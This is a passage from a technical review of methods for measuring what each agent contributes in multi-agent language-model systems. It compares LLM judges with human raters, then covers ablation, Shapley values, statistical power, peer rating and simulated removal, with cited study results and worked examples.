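*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also compared preferences, this time for a system's final output. Five agents each assess one aspect of a student's essay, and a sixth combines their comments into feedback. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared this feedback with human-written feedback and chose the better text on each of five criteria, such as relevance and helpfulness. Two of the researchers also chose the better text on each criterion for 12 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The average kappa between the judge and the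 settled choices was 0.139, compared with 0.578 between the first two researchers.

The judge's kappa was exactly 0 on two criteria, specificity and overall helpfulness. On both, the judge preferred the system's feedback for every essay in the full set. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives the same answer every time and the other doesn't, even if the two agree on most items. The zeros therefore don't show how often the judge was wrong, but they are consistent with a judge that made no distinctions. The sample of twelve pairs was also very small.

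The same system agreed much more closely with people when it scored the essays themselves from 0 to 6 using the exam's rubric. Its best version reached 0.813 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones.

The table compares what people and judges had to assess in these studies. Unless it says otherwise, the figures are kappas.

| What they assessed | What guided them | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with people |
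|---|---|---|---|
| One turn by an agent | A detailed rubric for the task | 0.874 | 0.851 |
| A description of a component | The correct description | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| A description of a whole circuit | The correct description | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Two pieces of essay feedback | Five short questions | 0.578 | 0.139 |
| Three importance scores for a memory | The character's goal and situation | Not measured | 29.3% matched; chance is about 33% |

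Agreement was high when people and judges applied a detailed standard and low when they had to form a preference. The judges in the last two rows are also older models, so the kind of question may not explain the whole difference. None of these studies asked people to estimate how much the final result would change without a given output.

### What human raters can and can't see

Human ratings have known weaknesses as measures of quality. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of model-written texts and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

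In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either cautiously or assertively and compared the crowd workers' error marks with their own more careful ones. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. Although the models are long out of date, the finding is about readers. If a critic agent writes very confidently, people may overrate it, and a judge that overrates it in the same way will appear accurate.

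Expert raters and precise rubrics can reduce these problems. But even an expert who reads a trace perfectly can't observe what would have happened without a given step. In the bridge example, three people and the judge might all call the critic's paragraphs useful, even though those paragraphs didn't change the solver's answer. The same problem arises when people label the decisive error in a failed run, unless someone corrects the error and reruns the system.

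The alternative annotator test can't detect a mistake that all the raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label. If all three raters wrongly called the critic's paragraphs useful, a judge that correctly called them useless would lose to each of the three.

Wu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to find the volume of a bag used in a university experiment on fish. On its third turn it opened an irrelevant page, and the judge gave that turn 0.066 out of 1. On the fourth it found the right source, and it went on to answer correctly. Most readers would probably agree that the third turn was poor, but they can't tell from the trace whether the agent would have gone straight to the right source without opening the wrong page, or whether that page helped it to search better. The experts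 who checked the judge had even less information, since they saw nothing after the turn they were scoring.

The circuit study gives direct evidence that human ratings of an intermediate output don't always reflect how much the stage that produced it contributes. People rated GPT-5.4's validation plans the soundest on average, at 1.71 out of 2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.41 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.24. But when Khan and colleagues ran the agent without its validation stage, the share of circuits it described correctly fell by only 3 percentage points with GPT-5.4, from 63% to 60%, compared with 14 points with Gemini and 10 with Claude.

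This is probably because GPT-5.4's code ran without errors only 52% of the time, compared with 80% for Gemini and 93% for Claude, so many of its good plans never produced usable evidence. The raters could still have been right about the plans. The comparison is rough because people rated plans for only 17 components, while the stage was removed for all 84 circuits, and removing it took away more than the plan.

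Low agreement with people is a poor guide to which part of a system matters. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and people agreed least on the importance of memories, then replaced only the part of the system that scores memories. On five-point scales, scores for the characters' behaviour changed by −0.17 to +0.22 points, depending on the model and the quality scored. Training smaller models on people's preferred outputs for all the parts raised their scores by 0.23 to 1.14 points. Model judges gave both sets of scores, and nobody replaced the other parts one at a time, so the experiment can't rank the parts.

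The objection is much weaker when the developer wants to measure quality. Whether a plan is easy to follow or an explanation is clear depends on its readers, so suitable readers' judgement may be the right standard, even if they disagree. When three reviewers graded the same law exam answers, the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. Nagl and colleagues therefore treat expert grades as a range of reasonable assessments and check whether the judge's grade falls within it. Comparing the judge with a replaceable human reviewer makes sense for this purpose. Raters can still be wrong about facts, so they need the sources just as a judge does.

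People can also help measure an agent's contribution when the final result, such as a report, has no answer key. But someone first has to run the system with and without the agent so that people can compare the two results.

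## Removing a component and measuring the loss

The most direct way to find out what an agent contributes is to run the system without it. For the invented four-agent system, this ablation means answering the same questions five times, once with the full team and once without each agent. Suppose the results are these:

| Agents running | Accuracy | Loss | Judge's mean score for the missing agent |
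|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 70% | | |
| No planner | 66% | 4 points | 8 |
| No searcher | 55% | 15 points | 6 |
| No solver | 40% | 30 points | 9 |
| No critic | 70% | 0 points | 7 |

The searcher had the lowest score from the judge, but cutting it would cost 15 points. Cutting the critic would apparently cost nothing.

The losses depend on what the system does when an agent is missing. In this example, the remaining agents continue with the messages they have, and if there is no solver, the critic's message counts as the answer. If the system returned nothing without a solver, the loss from removing the solver would be 70 points instead of 30.

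### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let $N$ be the set of all agents and $S$ any group of them. The value of the group, $v(S)$, is the system's average result when only the agents in $S$ take part. The result here is accuracy, but it could also be cost or a rubric score. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to study teams of models and sets the value of an empty team to a floor such as zero or chance performance.

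The leave-one-out effect of agent $i$ is the loss in the last example:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A positive number means that the team does worse without the agent, and a negative number means that it does better.

The four losses add up to 49 points, not 70, so they aren't shares of the system's accuracy. They also describe each agent in only one situation, with all the others present. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes every possible group of colleagues into account:

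$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of agent $i$ is the average rise in accuracy when $i$ joins the team, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the agents can be added one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose the planner and critic stay in place, and only the searcher and solver are added. Accuracy is 10% without either of them, since the critic has to answer without facts or a draft. If the searcher joins first, accuracy rises from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 points. If it joins after the solver, accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, a gain of 15 points. The searcher's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 22.5 points. The solver adds 45 points if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its value is 37.5 points.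 The two values add up to 60 points, the difference between 10% and 70%.

The Shapley value is the only way of assigning credit that has four properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal credit, an agent that never changes any result gets none, and an agent's credit under the sum of two measures is the sum of its credits under each. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is one term of the Shapley sum. With four agents, that term has a weight of one quarter.

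Calculating the Shapley value in full requires up to $2^n$ versions of a system with $n$ agents, while leave-one-out requires $n + 1$. With four agents, the Shapley value requires up to 16 versions and leave-one-out requires 5. With ten agents, the numbers are 1,024 and 11.

### What takes the agent's place

According to *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a contribution score has no meaning until someone specifies what happens to the agent, which groups of other agents the calculation covers, and which result it measures.

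Lu and colleagues define an agent's score as the change that the intervention causes, so removing the searcher would score −15. The agent with the highest removal score is therefore the least useful to the system. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, removing that agent raised the success rate by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%.

Removing an agent without replacing it tests whether the team needs the agent at all. But the gap can cause problems that have little to do with the quality of the agent's work, and removing one component sometimes changes another without anyone noticing. In one of the methods that Feng and colleagues tested, a "fuser" model merges the other models' answers. If they hadn't fixed the choice of fuser, it would have been the first model in the pool, so removing that model would also have replaced the fuser.

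Substituting a different model keeps the component's role and tests how much that role depends on the model filling it. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent with planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Modules outside the group $S$ still run, but on a small default model, Llama 3 8B. The paper tests all 16 combinations, and the resulting Shapley values measure how much each module gains from a better model. The choice of substitute matters. When Lu and colleagues used a model with only 3 billion parameters, it produced almost no useful actions, and the replacement had much the same effect as a removal.

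Rewriting an agent's prompt tests how much room the agent has to improve, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Lu and colleagues built a programming team in which only one agent, the coder, could write to the solution. In two versions of the team, removing the coder lowered success by 62 and 64 points, according to the Shapley calculation, but giving it an optimized prompt raised success by only 2 or 3 points.

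This difference matters to a developer who has time to improve only one agent. An earlier method chose the agent whose removal reduced performance the most. On WorkBench, improving that agent's prompt raised success by 4 points, while improving the prompt of the agent that gained most from a new one raised it by 11.

Corrupting an agent's output tests how much damage the agent could do. Other agents may detect a missing message and make up for it, but they may accept a false one. Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements at three strengths and also tried removing each agent separately. They compared each set of losses with their own estimate of contribution, which traces how content passes from agent to agent in a single run. On medical safety questions, the estimate had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the losses from strong corruption but 0.67 with those from removal, so the two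 interventions can't have ranked the agents identically. With weak corruption, the correlation was 0.56, perhaps because a slightly damaged message was still mostly useful.

(Simulated removal only predicts the effect, so someone has to check it against the real thing.)

### How concentrated importance is

Lu and colleagues compared interventions on four sets of tasks: crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five specialised workers, all running GPT-5.4, in one of four arrangements. Independent workers never communicate, while decentralised workers share findings as equals. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and writes the final answer. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can communicate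 with one another.

To measure how evenly importance is spread, Lu and colleagues convert the absolute size of each agent's effect into a share $p_i$ of the total and calculate the normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

This is 1 if all agents matter equally and 0 if a single agent accounts for everything. The losses of 4, 15, 30 and 0 points in the invented system give 0.63. On PlanCraft, with Shapley values as the effects, the results were:

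| What replaced the agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| The same role on another model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| The same role with a rewritten prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In teams with an orchestrator, removal concentrated importance in a few agents, mainly because the workers depend on the orchestrator. The other two interventions spread importance more evenly. In the decentralised team, which has no orchestrator, changing the model gave the most concentrated result of all.

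Agents' permissions can matter as much as how the agents are arranged. When the programming team worked independently, removing a component gave an entropy of just 0.11, because only the coder could write a solution.

An even spread doesn't mean that every agent matters. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B typically changed success by only about 1.2 points, and 46% of the changes were improvements. The entropy ignores the size and sign of the changes, so small random fluctuations can look like importance spread evenly among the agents. Some of the high entropy values for model replacement may be noise.

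### Which result to measure

An agent can help with one goal and hinder another, so its importance can depend on which goal is measured. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a simulated team of doctors and reviewers, by switching one role at a time from GPT-5-mini to a Qwen model. Switching the safety reviewer lowered the score on medical ethics questions by 8 points but lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by only 1 point, or one question out of 100. Switching the specialist slightly lowered accuracy and raised the ethics score by 6 points.

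The measured result can also be something inside the system. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, the router, to pass each question through a sequence of models, or experts, chosen from a pool of ten. The experts were copies of three models of similar size, with different amounts of randomness in their output. Each expert wrote the first 30 tokens of an answer, and the router used numerical representations of these openings to decide which experts to call.

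Their analysis method, INFORM, compares two measures of an expert's importance. One is how much probability the router puts on passing work to that expert from the others. The other is a gradient,

$$I(E_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{h_i} \log P(E_i \mid x) \right\rVert_2$$

where $h_i$ is the representation of the expert's opening and $P(E_i \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing that expert for question $x$. A large gradient means that a small change in what the expert wrote would greatly change its chance of selection. If the gradient is near zero, the router pays little attention to the content.

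Frequently chosen experts often had small gradients. Ghosh and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between how often an expert was chosen and the size of its gradient at five points during training. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 on programming problems, from 0.38 to 0.47 on grade-school mathematics and from 0.15 to 0.65 on general-knowledge questions. Only the 0.65 was statistically significant, but with just ten experts, no weaker correlation could have reached significance. All 15 correlations were positive, so frequency is probably of some use as a guide to influence, but it is unreliable.

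"Influence" here means influence on routing. Ghosh and colleagues state that a high gradient doesn't mean an expert is accurate or its answers are good. An expert could determine the router's choice with its first 30 tokens and then add nothing useful to the answer.

Removing the expert with the largest gradient shows how far routing and accuracy can come apart. Ghosh and colleagues measured the disturbance to routing with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

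| Task | Change in routing between experts (KL divergence) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.38 | 2.3 points |
| General knowledge | 2.37 | 5.8 points |
| Programming | 0.30 | 3.4 points |

On the mathematics problems, routing changed a lot but accuracy fell only slightly, probably because other experts could do the same job. Accuracy fell more on the programming problems, even though routing between experts changed much less. The choice of the first expert did change considerably there, and a bad start is hard to repair in code. The comparison is rough because the routing figures are averages over training, while accuracy was measured at the end. It still gives a good reason not to use disruption inside a system as a substitute for measuring its answers.

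The expert selected by gradient was not always the one whose removal disturbed routing most. It was on the mathematics problems, where removing the most frequently chosen expert instead gave a divergence of only 0.11. On the programming problems, removing the most frequently chosen expert gave a divergence of 0.81, compared with 0.30 for the expert selected by gradient.

### Redundant agents

Leave-one-out can miss valuable work when agents duplicate one another. Jiang and colleagues give an extreme example in which three agents all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them is enough, so $v(S)$ is 14 for every group except the empty one, which scores 0. The leave-one-out effect of each agent is

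$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = 14 - 14 = 0$$

An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the agents join in random order. The first agent to join raises the score from 0 to 14, and the others add nothing. Each agent comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 14/3, or about 4.7.

The zeros are correct, since removing any one of the three agents does not lower the score, but they do not show that all three can go. If a developer removes one agent and measures again, the remaining two will each still show an effect of zero. After a second removal, the last agent's effect will be 14 points. The Shapley value accounts for this by dividing the credit equally, which gives each agent 4.7 points. This makes it more useful than the single-removal measurement for sharing credit, but less useful for predicting the effect of deleting one agent, because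 no single removal lowers the score by 4.7 points.

Partial overlap is more common. In one of Jiang and colleagues' medical cases, the Shapley values of three agents were 3, 11 and 0, while their leave-one-out effects were 0, 8 and 0. You would get these numbers if the first two agents supplied the same content, worth 6 points, and the second also supplied content worth 8 points that no other agent had. Leave-one-out gives neither agent credit for the shared 6 points, while the Shapley value gives each agent 3.

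Across 50 medical cases, the two methods' rankings of the agents had an average Kendall's tau of 0.58. Feng and colleagues found similar disagreement in 64 comparisons from teams of four small models. The Pearson correlation was 0.66 and the Spearman correlation only 0.42, even though both methods used the same measured values. Leave-one-out almost always gave the lower score, as expected when the remaining models can compensate for the missing one.

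Removing the critic from the invented system could have produced a loss of 0 for the same reason. If the solver also checks its own work, the critic may catch only errors that the solver would have caught anyway. It would then be safe to remove the critic, but perhaps not to remove both the critic and the solver's self-check.

### An agent that nothing runs without

Removing an orchestrator can instead overstate its contribution. If it assigns all the work, the system can't run without it, and researchers commonly record the value of every group of agents without it as zero. This credits the orchestrator with everything its workers achieve.

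Suppose an orchestrator joins the three identical agents, and the system scores 14 if it has the orchestrator and at least one worker, and 0 otherwise. The orchestrator's leave-one-out effect is 14, and each worker's is 0. The Shapley value gives the workers only slightly more credit. The orchestrator raises the score to 14 whenever at least one worker has joined before it, which happens in three quarters of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 10.5. The three workers share the remaining 3.5, or about 1.2 each, although they do all the work on the task itself.

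The 10.5 fairly measures how badly the system would fail without an orchestrator. But it doesn't show that this orchestrator is good at its job, since a mediocre one that passed the question along would get the same score. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The orchestrator's Shapley value was between 16 and 34 points in every team that had one, higher than that of any other agent in those teams. Running it on a different model changed success by between −4 and +3 points.

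Replacing the orchestrator with a fixed script might be better than removing it outright. Lu and colleagues' software already falls back on a generic plan when it can't read the orchestrator's plan. Using that plan for every task would keep the workers running and measure what the orchestrator's own planning adds.

### When leave-one-out is enough

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the Spearman correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings averaged 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for rewritten prompts and 0.66 for model replacement. The rankings agreed best when one agent was essential, such as the coder or an orchestrator, because both methods then put that agent far ahead of the rest. This accounts for some of the agreement, since the correlation fell by 0.11 on average when Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place for every calculation and compared only the others.

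The grader's scores agreed least with the losses measured by removal when agents duplicated each other's work. On WorkBench, two workers had the same role, handling customer records and email, and removing any one of most of the agents made almost no difference. The correlation between the scores and the losses was 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralised ones. It rose back to 0.90 in centralised teams, where the orchestrator again stood out.

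A poor ranking doesn't always lead to poor decisions, since the order of agents makes little difference when their effects are nearly equal. Lu and colleagues applied each intervention to the top-ranked agent, then to the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rate over these stages. Ranking by leave-one-out instead of Shapley values lowered the average by only 0.4 percentage points.

Leave-one-out is probably the sensible place for most developers to start. It used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than the full calculation, which tests every group of agents. On the document-research tasks, one round of removals across all four arrangements cost about $1,900 with leave-one-out and $4,200 with every group. If several agents show no effect, the developer can remove them in pairs to check for redundancy, which is still far cheaper than testing every group.

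### How many tasks it takes

Removing an agent changes the messages that every later agent receives, and language models' outputs also vary from run to run. Some tasks that failed with the agent will therefore succeed without it, even if the agent was useful. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 14 succeed only with the planner, 10 succeed only without it, and 76 have the same result both times. Removing the planner then lowers the success rate by 4 points.

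If $b$ tasks are lost and $c$ are gained out of $n$, the standard error of the loss is

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2}$$

The standard error here is $\frac{1}{10}\sqrt{0.24 - 0.0016}$, or about 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the loss itself. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 14 points, so the planner might be helping considerably or doing some harm. Using different tasks for the two versions would raise the standard error to about 6.6 points.

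If the planner really is worth 4 points, an experiment with 100 tasks has only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a statistically significant loss. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, at the usual 5% threshold, the number of tasks has to be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.2384}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}170$$

The developer needs about 1,200 tasks, each run with and without the planner. Assessing the searcher takes far fewer. If removing it causes 20 of 100 tasks to fail that had succeeded, and 5 to succeed that had failed, the 95% interval for the 15-point loss runs from about 6 to 24 points, which is enough to show that the searcher helps.

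Showing that an agent contributes nothing is harder. The net loss of 0 from removing the critic could come from 9 tasks lost and 9 gained, which gives an interval of about 8 points either way. With an interval that wide, the critic could contribute as much as the planner, or twice as much. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,700 tasks.

Running the unchanged system twice shows how many results change by chance. If 20 of the 100 tasks change their result, then removing the planner probably didn't cause most of the 24 changes in the planner's experiment. Running each task several times averages out this noise, but it doesn't help if the 100 tasks are unrepresentative. Lu and colleagues ran every version three times. When they repeated the same removals on PlanCraft, the Spearman correlation between the results was still only 0.76 to 0.86, so even a perfect substitute for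 removal probably wouldn't agree with the removal results much better than that.

Scoring adds further noise when the final result has no answer key. Jiang and colleagues had a model check each answer to their medical questions against a list of criteria three times, with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdicts on the full team's answer still split two to one on 5% of the criteria, and 22% of the criteria had a split for at least one group of agents. Jiang and colleagues left these criteria out of their main comparison. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by using only tasks that a program could score.

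Noise can also make a real relationship look weak. Feng and colleagues compared how well models perform alone with their leave-one-out effects in teams. Across five pools of models and three families of methods for combining them, they found no significant correlation in 12 of the 15 cases. The strongest correlation was only 0.29. Overlap between models is a good explanation, since a strong model adds little to a team that already has several. But one of the test sets had only 99 questions, and random error in the leave-one-out effects would also have weakened the correlations.

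A developer who removes the agent with the smallest measured loss will tend to pick one whose loss was underestimated by chance, even with a reasonable number of tasks. Lu and colleagues addressed this by ranking the agents on 100 tasks and testing the chosen removals on 200 others.

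## Do judges' scores match the effect of removing an agent?

In the invented system, the judge's mean scores were 9 for the solver, 8 for the planner, 7 for the critic and 6 for the searcher. Removing each agent lowered accuracy by 30 points for the solver, 4 for the planner, 0 for the critic and 15 for the searcher. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the drops in accuracy is 0.4. The solver ranks first on both measures, but the searcher ranks last by score and second by the effect of its removal.

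Four agents are too few to show whether a judge's scores match the effect of removing an agent. A judge that ranked them at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.4 or more with the removal ranking in nine of the 24 possible orderings, including one that matched it exactly. Researchers therefore compare judges' scores with the effects of removal across many questions, several teams, or every possible combination of the same agents.

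### Agents that rate one another

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way to score each agent's contribution without removing any agents, in which they rate one another. In this system, DyLAN, several agents answer the same question over a few rounds, and each reads the answers from the round before. Each agent also rates those answers from 1 to 5, which requires one extra sentence in the prompt.

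DyLAN scales each agent's ratings so that they add up to 1, then works backwards from the last round. The agents that agree on the final answer share one unit of credit equally. Each of them passes its credit back to the previous round in proportion to its ratings:

$$I_{t-1,i} = \sum_j I_{t,j}\, w_{t-1,i,j}$$

Here $I_{t,j}$ is the credit of agent $j$ in round $t$, and $w_{t-1,i,j}$ is the scaled rating that agent $j$ gives to agent $i$'s answer from the previous round. An agent's importance score is its total credit over all rounds.

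Suppose agents A, B and C answer in two rounds, and only A and B agree at the end. A and B each get a credit of 0.5 for the last round, and C gets none. If A's scaled ratings of the three first-round answers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the credits for the first round are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The totals are 0.85 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.20 for C. C's ratings don't affect the scores because C has no credit to pass back. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the scores would be the same if C were right and the other two were wrong.

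Liu and colleagues used the scores to choose smaller teams. On 164 programming problems, a team of twelve agents solved 76.2%, and the eight with the best scores solved 82.9%. A random selection solved 75.6%, and a team that GPT-4 picked from descriptions of the roles solved 78.0%. The scores seem to contain information that the role descriptions don't, although the team chosen by score solved only eight more problems than GPT-4's team. On questions from five exam subjects, selecting agents by score again did better than GPT-4's selection, 73.6% to 66.7%.

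Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the agents' actual contributions, and they report a further check that supports this. But because the selection experiment only involves picking a good eight agents out of twelve, it can succeed as long as most of the harmful or useless agents score in the bottom third. The order within each group could be completely wrong.

### Asking agents to disregard a colleague

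An approach closer to ablation is to ask the other agents what they would have answered without a particular agent. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called IntrospecLOO, which adds one round to the end of a debate. In that round, each remaining agent has to rethink the question while disregarding a named agent's responses, then give an updated answer. The change in the team's accuracy is used to estimate the leave-one-out effect.

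The appeal is the cost. Suppose four agents debate for three rounds, the question takes 100 tokens, each answer takes 200 and the extra instruction takes 30. By Cui and colleagues' formulas, a new debate without one agent uses 3 × (100 + 800 + 600), or 4,500 tokens, while the extra round uses 3 × (30 + 200), or 690. (Neither figure includes sending the earlier conversation to the model again.)

Cui and colleagues compared the estimates with real leave-one-out debates on arithmetic problems, exam questions and short biographies of computer scientists. Each team had three, four or five agents, with one running on a weak model, Baichuan2-7B, and the rest on GPT-3.5. When they left out one of the GPT-3.5 agents, the estimated and real changes in the team's accuracy were in the same direction in six of the nine comparisons. The real changes averaged 5.1 points in size, and the estimates were off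 by an average of 3.9 points. Some of that error is noise, since the results typically varied by 3 to 5 points between repetitions.

Large effects were easier to detect. In a team with two strong and two weak agents, removing a strong one lowered accuracy on the exam questions by 26.6 points, and IntrospecLOO estimated a loss of 27.5. On the arithmetic problems, the actual loss was 18.4 points and the estimate was 15.3.

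A revealing case is a team with three weak agents and one strong one. The weak agents answered about 48% of arithmetic problems correctly in the full debate, but only 32% when they debated without the strong agent. When they debated with it and were then told to disregard it, they still got 46%, probably because each weak agent had already absorbed the strong agent's reasoning and could still use answers from the other weak agents, which had absorbed it too. As a result, IntrospecLOO estimated the strong agent's value to the team at 10 points, when the real figure was 24.8.

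Cui and colleagues nevertheless consider the two methods consistent, partly because nearly all their points lie within the limits of a Bland-Altman plot. This plot shows the differences between two measurements, with limits at 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average difference. About 95% of points usually lie within the limits however badly the measurements disagree, because larger disagreements push the limits further apart. For the nine comparisons above, the limits are roughly −8 and +11 points, and all nine fall inside. A method that can be wrong by that much is of little use for measuring effects that average 5 points.

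### Simulated removal against real removal

A developer can show the trace of a finished run to an outside judge instead of asking the agents. Lu and colleagues tested this form of simulated removal with a prompt that contains the task and every agent's transcript, each labelled as active or removed. The judge has to disregard the removed agents and answer 1 if the task would still succeed or 0 if it wouldn't.

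They then compared the predictions with real runs for every possible group of agents (31 groups for a team of five, or 63 with an orchestrator). The test therefore doesn't depend on the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values, because both are calculated from the same group results. The four judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also ran the agents.

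On PlanCraft, the Minecraft-like crafting tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of instances. Most errors were predictions of success for attempts that failed. In the two structures with an orchestrator, the groups actually succeeded on only 11% to 15% of tasks on average, so a judge that always predicted failure would probably have been more accurate there.

The table shows how well each judge's predicted success rates for the groups matched the real ones on PlanCraft. Each cell lists R-squared, then the Spearman correlation.

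| Structure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −17.90 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.47 | −0.77 / 0.43 | −1.05 / 0.47 |
| Decentralised | −10.21 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.72 | −1.12 / 0.56 | −2.03 / 0.52 |
| Centralised | −39.48 / 0.67 | −15.61 / 0.74 | −21.46 / 0.69 | −11.93 / 0.80 |
| Hybrid | −7.79 / −0.06 | −2.16 / −0.08 | −2.16 / 0.01 | −0.99 / 0.14 |

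#### How R-squared and rank correlation come apart

A constant error lowers R-squared but leaves the order unchanged, as the example of the stricter rater showed. Suppose four groups really succeed on 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of tasks, and the judge predicts 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The order is perfect, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But each prediction is 40 points too high, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4 \times 40^2}{7.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 7.5^2} = 1 - \frac{6400}{125} \approx -50$$

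R-squared depends as much on its denominator, which measures the spread of the real success rates, as on the judges' errors. If the real rates were 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the same errors of 40 points would give an R-squared of −2.2. Some of the most extreme values in the experiment therefore come from groups whose real success rates hardly differed. On BrowseComp-Plus, the document-research tasks, the full team of independent agents succeeded only 4% of the time, and every smaller group also did badly. The judges predicted success rates between 20% and 50%, and R-squared was between −2,551 and −1,532.

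A judge with a negative R-squared can still be useful for measuring contribution. An agent's leave-one-out effect is the difference in score between two groups, so an error that is the same for both cancels out. In the example, the judge's scores drop by 5 points from the best group to the next one, which matches the true difference.

The real errors were less uniform, however. On the LiveCodeBench programming tasks, no group without the coder can solve anything. When the agents worked independently, the judges' predictions mostly reflected this, with success rates of 0% to 10% for such groups. When the agents communicated, the judges predicted substantially higher rates, which understates the coder's contribution. For the decentralised team, Shapley values calculated from the predictions spread importance almost evenly across the agents, with an entropy of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfectly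 even. The entropy was only 0.15 when agents were actually removed, because the coder accounted for nearly all the importance.

This looks like the same problem IntrospecLOO has. The transcripts come from a run that included the coder, so the other agents' messages probably discuss and build on its code. A judge that ignores only the coder's own messages still sees the coder's influence in the rest of the transcript.

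But poor counterfactual reasoning can't explain the judge's errors with independent agents, which never see one another's work. Removing one agent leaves the others' attempts unchanged, apart from random variation, and the system succeeds if any remaining attempt does. The judge mainly has to recognise whether an attempt it can already see worked, and on PlanCraft and BrowseComp-Plus it often mistook failures for successes.

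#### What a high rank correlation can hide

Rank correlations varied widely between tasks and team structures. These are the lowest and highest among the four judges:

| Tasks | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.18 to 0.47 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.80 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| WorkBench | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.85 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
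| BrowseComp-Plus | −0.77 to −0.72 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.92 | −0.27 to 0.23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.83 |

Results were most erratic on BrowseComp-Plus. All four judges ranked the groups of independent agents nearly backwards, although success rates were so low that the real differences must have been small. None of the correlations for the hybrid team was statistically significant. R-squared was negative in 50 of the 64 combinations of judge, task set and structure, so in most cases the predictions were worse than predicting the average success rate for every group.

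Of the 64 correlations, 25 are 0.76 or higher, and even repeated rounds of real removal correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86 in Lu and colleagues' tests on PlanCraft. But these correlations measure how well a judge ranks groups, and it can do that while barely distinguishing between most of the agents. Four programming agents form 15 groups, and the seven without the coder always fail. Suppose a judge gives one score to all eight groups with the coder and a lower one to the rest. If those eight groups all have different success rates, the judge gets a Spearman correlation of 0.91, even though its scores don't distinguish between the planner, the tester and the reviewer. That is higher than any of the four real judges got on these tasks.

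An orchestrator has the same effect in centralised and hybrid teams, where groups of agents without one rarely succeed. In the judge's predictions for the centralised team on BrowseComp-Plus, credit was so concentrated on the orchestrator that the Shapley values had an entropy of 0.16, compared with 0.63 when agents were actually removed.

#### Stronger judges and better prompts

More capable judges were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 had the lowest R-squared in every PlanCraft structure, well below the smaller GPT-5-mini, because it overestimated success even more. On BrowseComp-Plus with a centralised team, GPT-5-mini was the worst at ranking (0.36) and the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best (0.92).

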